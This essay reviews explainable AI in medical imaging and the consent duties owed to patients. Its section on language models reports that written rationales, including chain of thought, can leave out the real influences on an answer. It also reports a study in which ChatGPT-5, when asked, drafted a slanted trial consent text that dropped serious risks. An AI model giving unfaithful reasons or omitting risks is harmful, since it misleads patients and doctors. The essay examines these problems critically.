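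An explanation is faithful if it identifies what influenced the model. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of saliency map on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed parts of each image, starting with those the map ranked most important, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. They summarised this in a score that is lower for more faithful maps.

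The outcome depended on how Poolpol and colleagues removed the parts. When they blacked them out, removing parts at random scored 0.355, and the five methods tested this way scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so by that test the maps were practically worthless. When they made the network ignore the parts instead, random removal scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. They trust the second test more, because black patches produce images unlike anything the network has seen. If they are right, the better maps contain real information about the network.

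A doctor could not have picked out the better maps by eye. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the methods tied to a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet their scores across the test set differed considerably. The study was limited by its small test set of 116 scans and a network that was right only 57 percent of the time. Still, a hospital that wants to show patients saliency maps would need to run this kind of test on its own system. It might also have to choose between explanations, since different methods can explain the same prediction differently. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) explored this problem with critical-care clinicians in Australia.

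### Do they help doctors catch errors?

Doctors need help recognizing wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how large a drop in accuracy a useful explanation would have to counteract.

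Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of a model's explanations separately from the effect of its estimates. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. Working alone, they were off by 23.5 days on average. With the model's estimate, the error fell to 15.7 days. When they also saw explanations, which compared parts of the scan with parts of training images, it fell to 14.3 days, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without, and neither the clinicians' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit. The clinicians' confidence still rose slightly. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and sonographers do not normally estimate fetal age by eye.

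*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a much larger experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The biased advice alone may have caused the whole drop, so the result is evidence that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but not that they did harm.

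Other studies are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists in a 2024 study were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with general ones based on prototypes. A 2023 study found that less experienced clinicians benefited the most and that experts did not benefit significantly.

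Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Methods that highlight regions, including saliency maps, often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts did better on both measures in several studies, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result on prototypes. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile". They excluded 90 papers at the last stage of selection because no health professional had taken part in the evaluation.

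The methods that Ursin and colleagues describe as the most common in medicine have the weakest support for the most important task at the fourth level, knowing when to challenge a result. Doctors can also catch errors without explanations. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the second reader read a case after a mistaken AI as when they read it after a mistaken human.

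### Must accuracy cost understanding?

Ursin and colleagues assume that more accurate systems are harder to understand. They say that K-nearest-neighbour models are less accurate than deep networks, but give no figures. The claim is plausible for images. In the example above, somebody had to choose to measure width and raggedness, whereas a deep network can find useful patterns that nobody thought of. If this helps it find more cancers, insisting on the simpler model would lead to avoidable deaths.

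But a model can score well in testing and still be inaccurate in the clinic. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk also performed well in testing. Graziani and colleagues point out that physicians quickly understood its flaw because the analysis expressed it as a clinical feature, "presence of asthma". Such a flaw is easier to spot in a list of patient characteristics than in millions of pixels, none of which has a medical meaning on its own.

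Some designs aim for both accuracy and explainability. The model that Nicolson and colleagues used is a deep network that reaches its estimate by comparing parts of images, so the comparison is part of the calculation. On its own, the model was off by 9.4 days on average, far less than the clinicians. This shows that a model with built-in explanations can be accurate, but testing the trade-off requires a comparison with the best opaque model for the same task.

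The hip-fracture model that relied on scanner type supports both sides. Its accuracy was misleading, which is a reason to look inside such models. But the researchers discovered this by testing the model on carefully matched images, without needing to explain any single result. For a patient, the quality of testing therefore matters at least as much as whether the model is simple or opaque.

### Language models as explainers

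Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can now produce fluent explanations on demand and draft whole radiology reports, whereas Gale's system filled in a sentence with a vocabulary of 26 words. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites evaluations of the previous model from the company Harrison.ai, whose drafts were found clinically acceptable in 65.4 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for radiologists' reports. In a comparison of several models, the rate of hallucinations (invented findings) ranged from 5.7 to 53.8 percent.

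A report can also be correct about the image and wrong about the reasons for the diagnosis. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. If it gives its reasons after the answer, those reasons need not match the computation that produced the answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain of thought. This text can influence the answer, but it may omit other influences, such as a scanner label in the corner of the image. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) lists written rationales and saliency maps among the methods that can make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

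Written reasons persuade people whether or not they are faithful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which plain-language explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct AI advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The explanations did not help with wrong advice, which participants overrode 40.0 percent of the time without them and 37.7 percent with them. In a study with doctors in dermatology, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects named in its title.

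Patients may be more likely than doctors to trust wrong AI advice when it comes with an explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments that compared several kinds of explanation, including some by language models. Lay participants who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. A patient who asks for a fourth-level explanation could therefore be more convinced by a wrong diagnosis than one who asks for no explanation.

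Language models look more promising for the second and third levels, where a doctor can check the text against known facts about the system. The models can adapt their explanations to the patient, but *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found in simulated diagnostic tasks that these were often too complex even after the models had adjusted them to the patient's education. The emotional warmth of the responses also varied with the diagnosis and the patient's education.

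Ursin's 2025 paper with Pranab Rudra, Sabine Salloch and others, *Large language models for surgical informed consent*, takes an ethical perspective on simulated empathy (Ursin, *Publications*, 2026). This matters for consent because a patient may take sympathetic wording as a sign that someone has understood their situation and is looking after their interests.

Their 2026 paper, *Algorithmic Nudging for Clinical Trial Participation*, examines recruitment to a cancer trial that tested a treatment in humans for the first time. According to TU Braunschweig's *New paper* (2026), the researchers had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts: one from standard instructions, one that had to be strictly neutral and one that subtly encouraged people to enrol. The encouraging version emphasised close monitoring, reversibility and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the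 other two disclosed, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm.

The case study shows that a hospital or sponsor could make a consent text misleading with a short instruction that patients never see. Leaving out a risk of bleeding is more than a nudge, because it breaches the ordinary duty of disclosure however readable the text is. The study covers one trial and one model, and the researchers asked for the slant, so it does not show how often a model would slant a text unprompted. It also did not measure whether the text changed anyone's decision.

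Rudra and colleagues propose making neutrality the default and banning instructions that favour recruitment. They also want independent scrutiny of how developers tune the models, records of prompts and outputs that ethics committees can check, and a clear account of which kinds of influence are permissible. These safeguards would help with slanted wording and missing risks, but they would not reveal whether a neutral, well-written reason for a diagnosis was the real one.

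## Objections and rival answers about what patients must be told

Several ethicists hold that doctors do not owe patients an explanation, which would make weak explanation methods less of a problem for consent. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further and argues that doctors need not even mention the AI. If Hatherley is right, doctors do not owe every patient even the lowest of the four levels.

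### Must doctors always mention the AI?

Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asks whether it is wrong for a doctor not to tell patients about using AI, which is a narrower question than whether telling them would be good. He considers only software that supports a doctor's decision and does not keep learning after approval. He examines four arguments for a duty to disclose and finds none of them convincing.

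Hatherley illustrates the opposing view by quoting a 2021 remark by Ursin and colleagues that silence may amount to deceit. That remark was about IDx-DR, which makes a diagnosis without a doctor and so falls outside the limits Hatherley sets. The 2023 framework, which deals with decision support in radiology, would have been a better target. Hatherley does not cite it, but the objections are still relevant to it.

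Some defend disclosure by pointing to the risks of cyber-attacks with doctored images, poor performance in new hospitals and bias. Hatherley thinks they exaggerate the danger of doctored images, which criminals would mostly use for insurance fraud and which simple detectors catch reliably. Ransomware has already shut down operating theatres, yet nobody asks doctors to warn patients about it. Hatherley argues that hospitals should respond to poor performance and bias by fixing the system, restricting it or not using it. They can test it on real cases before anyone acts on its output. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the people who could have reduced it.

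Hatherley also sees a double standard, since doctors do not warn patients about their own unconscious prejudices. Critics reply that biases in opaque software are hidden and that doctors come to trust the software too much. Hatherley answers that experts often distrust algorithms and overrule them. But in the mammogram experiment described above, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, which suggests that such distrust is not a dependable safeguard.

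These objections count against the 2021 checklist, which has doctors mention cyber-attacks and bias, and against the duty to communicate general risks at the level of intelligibility. They are less convincing for risks that remain after careful testing. Surgeons do what they can to prevent infections but still tell patients about the remaining risk. Similarly, an AI system may be good enough to use but miss more tumours in scarred lungs, which is worth knowing for a patient whose lungs are scarred. In any case, Ursin and colleagues base the duty to mention the AI on honesty, autonomy and what patients probably want to know, rather than on risk.

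Hatherley's objection to the argument from rights does not undermine the framework, for a similar reason. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm hold that patients may refuse any diagnosis involving AI, because people have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as AI taking control of key institutions. Patients cannot refuse AI they do not know about. Hatherley replies that people also have rational concerns about managed care, the cost-control arrangements of American health insurers, and that this does not give them a right to treatment outside it. Once X-ray and ECG machines contain machine learning, hospitals would also have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who refuse. This is a serious practical problem for a right to refuse, but a doctor can tell patients about the AI without promising an alternative.

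The argument from materiality is closest to Ursin's claim about what patients want to know. In the version Hatherley discusses, a fact is material if hearing it would lead a substantial number of patients to decide differently. Hatherley objects that patients' preferences cannot determine what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment if they learned their doctor was gay, but the doctor would not be obliged to tell them. This is a good objection to Ursin's claim as it stands, because doctors don't have a duty to disclose information just because patients are likely to want it. Ursin and colleagues could add that the information must concern how the doctor reached the medical decision, which would exclude the doctor's sexuality.

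Hatherley would not accept this addition either. Following the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, Hatherley compares AI to other things that shape a doctor's judgement but that doctors do not disclose, such as half-remembered lectures and their last thirty patients. The comparison is weaker for radiology software, which examines the patient's own scan and produces its own reading. A colleague's second opinion seems a closer comparison, and it is not obvious that doctors must always tell patients about those.

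Hatherley adds that people's distrust of algorithms may not extend to doctors who use them. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a survey of 51 patients with localized prostate cancer at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium. The patients read about a tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and MRI scans to help decide whether someone needed a biopsy. When asked whether they would be willing to use such tools, 45.1 percent said yes, 45.1 percent were uncertain and 9.8 percent said no. More than half might therefore hesitate if they learned that their doctor used one. But the scenario was hypothetical, and a sample this small from one hospital cannot show how many patients would actually refuse.

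Whether it is irrational to hesitate over medical AI depends on the patient. Hatherley could call such hesitation irrational because people often avoid algorithms even when these outperform humans, and a "reasonable" patient would not. But a patient from a group that was rare in the training data has a sensible reason to hesitate, and can act on it only after hearing that AI is involved.

The last of the four arguments is that AI threatens autonomy because its recommendations reflect particular values. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for instance, favoured treatments that prolong life over those that preserve its quality. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows what the system favours can still discuss the options with the patient. Opacity may also leave the doctor unable to say why the system suggested one disease and not another, but Hatherley points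 out that disclosure does not help, because the doctor would still have to say "the AI told me so".

Hatherley quotes the charge of deception, but none of this answers it. A patient who asks whether AI was used to analyze a scan deserves a true answer, even if the fact is immaterial. For patients who do not ask, the charge depends on what they assume. In the Liège survey, 68.6 percent reported no previous use of AI in diagnostics and another 23.5 percent were unsure. If AI is used to analyze such a patient's scan and nobody mentions it, the patient will often be left with a false belief. Hatherley could reply that a false belief about something immaterial wrongs no one, so for patients who do not ask, the argument from deception depends on some version of the argument from materiality.

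Hatherley's own argument against mandatory disclosure is that a hospital could excuse a poor system by saying it had told the patient, and that routine notices could make careless use look acceptable. Hatherley gives no example of this happening, but the idea that consent shifts some responsibility to patients has defenders. According to *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (2024), patients should decide whether AI plays a part in their care, and those who choose it accept its shortcomings and some responsibility for a bad outcome. This asks too much of patients, who cannot check how well a hospital tested its software. Even with the patient's consent, a hospital should be responsible for careless use of AI, just as a surgeon is responsible for a careless operation.

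### Does consent require the reasons for a result?

A doctor could accept the duty to mention the AI and still deny that patients are entitled to know why it gave a particular result. Alex John London made the best-known argument for this position in 2019. He points out that the causes of many diseases are poorly understood and that doctors often do not know how their treatments work. Doctors therefore rely on associations that trials have established, and careful testing has often proved more reliable than the theories meant to explain the results. London argues that demanding explanations only from AI would be a double standard, and that patients would suffer avoidable harm if the demand led hospitals to choose a less accurate system.

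*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found that London and Floridi had come to represent two opposing camps. Opinion had not moved towards either over the six years covered. Supporters of London's view cite paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as treatments that work for reasons doctors only partly understand.

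The comparison with drugs overlooks the difference between not knowing how a drug works and not knowing why this patient should take it. A psychiatrist may be unable to explain how lithium stabilises mood but can still say, "You have had two manic episodes, and lithium prevented further ones in many people like you." An opaque diagnostic system may leave the doctor without any such reason. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, discusses London's lithium example and argues that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, no matter how reliable the AI is. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or where the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestions.

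A radiologist normally confirms an AI's result independently. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability treat AI as though it decided alone. If the radiologist can also see the tumour, they can give the patient reasons for the diagnosis even though nobody knows how the software reached its result. That would satisfy most of the curiosity that Ursin and colleagues attribute to patients. Explaining a diagnosis is harder when the system detects something no human can see, for example when it predicts a future cancer from a scan that looks normal. The doctor can then offer the patient only the system's record of accuracy.

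Critics also doubt that this record is as good as evidence from a drug trial. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a model for diabetic retinopathy that outperformed expert ophthalmologists in training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They reply that better information about a system's development and data would reveal such weaknesses without an explanation of each result. In Ursin's terms, this remedy is interpretability, the third level.

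Ploug and Holm also stop at the third level. They want patients to be able to contest a diagnosis, but the information they list for this purpose, which Ursin and colleagues adopted, does not include the system's reasons. A patient could use the list to notice that the hospital had entered an old scan or that the developers had tested the system only on much younger people, or to ask whether a doctor had looked at the image at all. But the list would not reveal an error in a particular result. If the software mistook the scar of an old infection for a tumour, the patient could correct the mistake only after learning which shadow the software had reacted to. Ursin and colleagues mention that well-informed patients may notice things their doctors missed, which is a better reason for the fourth level than curiosity. However, patients would need an accurate explanation of how the model reached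 its result, and the methods tested so far do not guarantee one.

Those who favour explanations most often appeal to shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical evidence and the patient values and preferences. Freyer and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, summarise several papers arguing that doctor and patient cannot decide together if neither understands the AI's recommendation. Others reply that the average patient could not follow a full causal explanation, or that consent rests largely on trust in medicine as an institution.

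What patients need to be told depends largely on the decision they face. A man considering a prostate biopsy has to weigh the chance of finding a dangerous cancer against pain, infection and the possible treatment of a harmless one, so he needs to know how likely cancer is and how far to trust the estimate. The software's reasons for the estimate add little. Reasons are more useful when a system recommends a treatment, because the recommendation may rest on a goal that the patient does not share.

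Freyer and colleagues reviewed the ethical literature on whether AI in healthcare must be explainable. In April 2024 they searched three databases, found 1,524 different documents and kept the 44 that took a position and gave reasons. Of these, 17 required explainability and 27 rejected a general requirement. Ursin's 2023 paper is among the 27, in a group of ten that make the requirement depend on the circumstances. Adding these ten to the 17 gives 27 papers that accept a need for explainability in at least some cases, so the opposition is weaker than the original split suggests.

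The two sides are also closer on what people should know. Fifteen of the 44 papers call for openness about risks and benefits, and 13 of those fifteen reject a general requirement of explainability. Those 13 would thus accept much of what Ursin and colleagues place at the second and third levels. Freyer and colleagues suspect there is more agreement than their figures show, because authors use the terms differently. The review mostly concerns whether a hospital may use an opaque system, and a paper can answer that question without saying what a doctor must tell the patient. For example, in an earlier paper that the review counts among the 17, Hatherley and two colleagues argued for models that are explainable by design.

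### Rival schemes for the consultation

Recent proposals turn these positions into instructions for hospitals and doctors. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a consent talk of 60 to 90 seconds. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, give hospitals a procedure for deciding whether to introduce a system. Ursin, Salloch and Rudra's *Handlungsempfehlungen aus dem Zukunftsdiskurs „Mein Doktor, die KI und ich“* (Hannover, January 2025) gives recommendations from a public dialogue called "My doctor, AI and me".

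| Scheme | Mention the AI? | Information about the system | Reasons for the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four levels (2023) | Always | More for serious decisions, if the patient wants it | For the most serious decisions, if the patient wants them |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, but afterwards in emergencies | Purpose, main limits and groups for whom it works less well | No fixed place in the short talk |
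| Allen and colleagues | If the patient deals with the system directly | How confident doctors are in it | Not required |
| Hannover recommendations | Yes | How AI works, its benefits, risks and limits, and the use of data | When needed |

Li and colleagues begin disclosure with one sentence stating that AI will assist the doctor and that a human remains responsible. Next comes a 30-second "AI Fact Label" in plain language, which might warn that the system is less reliable for people over 75. Patients who want more detail can follow a link. The doctor then asks patients to explain in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are, and offers a review by humans only.

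This is the most practical of the schemes, and unlike the framework, it includes a check that the patient has understood. It is untested, since Li and colleagues present no new patient data. After the label, the doctor has at most a minute for the patient's answer, any correction and the offer of a human review, which is very little for someone who has just learned that they may have cancer. Li and colleagues also propose tracking patients' trust, and give a median of at least 4 out of 5 as an example target. That is a strange goal for a consent talk, because a patient who has understood that the system works badly for people like them should trust it less.

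Allen and colleagues side with London. They would judge a system by its risks and the evidence for its performance, whether or not anyone can explain its results. They cite paracetamol and statins in support, but statins are a poor example because pharmacologists know which enzyme they block. Savulescu, one of those colleagues, had earlier co-written another of the 17 papers in the Freyer review, which demanded interpretable models for selecting embryos.

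Allen and colleagues multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of the estimates, which is 1 divided by confidence. Low confidence therefore makes a risk count for more, which is sensible, but they calculate expected benefits in the same way. Suppose a harm and a benefit both have a size of 10, with probabilities of 10 and 20 percent. At full confidence, the risk is 1 and the expected benefit is 2. If confidence falls to one half, the figures become 2 and 4. The difference doubles, so weaker evidence would make the system look more worthwhile. Allen and colleagues leave the final weighing to discussion among clinicians, who could correct for this, but anyone who wants testing to replace explanation needs a sound way to account for the strength of the evidence.

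Allen and colleagues' rule for consent also has a gap. Under it, patients must have a choice if they deal with a system directly, as they would with a chatbot that prepares them for surgery. Hospitals may introduce other systems, which Allen and colleagues describe as administrative, without asking. Software that looks for lung cancer on an X-ray fits neither category, because the patient never deals with it but it can influence whether they have an operation. If direct contact is the test, the rule would let a doctor keep silent about this software, even though Ursin and colleagues want the fullest explanation in such a case.

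The Hannover recommendations came out of four events in 2024 with 173 attendances in total. The events included a citizens' conference with 20 participants and a training session for 47 doctors. Ursin, Salloch and Rudra do not cite the four levels, but their advice is close to them. Patients should learn how AI works in general and how their doctor is using it, and may decline to know more. Doctors should be able to explain a result "bei Bedarf" (when needed). Ursin, Salloch and Rudra do not specify who decides when that is, and they drop the rule that more serious decisions call for more explanation. The handling of patients' data has a separate recommendation, as it did in the 2021 checklist.

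Participants disagreed about how much they wanted to hear. One group at the citizens' conference, playing patients, wanted to know and understand everything and to decide for themselves. Others said too much information causes stress. During the discussions with doctors and the public, someone raised London's question of whether a system that works well has to be explainable in every detail. People who spend a Saturday discussing medical AI are probably more interested in it than most patients, so the events show a range of wishes but not how common each is.

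Koshmanova and colleagues found a similar division when they interviewed 16 patients in Liège. Some wanted more information to take part in decisions, while others preferred to rely on their doctor. One did not understand where the AI's information came from, which is a question for the third level. Several wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible for the decision, and the wish for human contact was just as prominent. In the survey, about half of the 28 hesitant or unwilling patients were highly concerned about losing human contact. These findings support asking patients how much they want to know, as the framework recommends. They also suggest that many would care more about who is responsible than about how the software reached its result.

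The researchers also interviewed 11 physicians, and one radiologist was hesitant to bring AI into clinical reports. If a report does not mention the software, the urologist who discusses it with the patient may not know there is anything to disclose.
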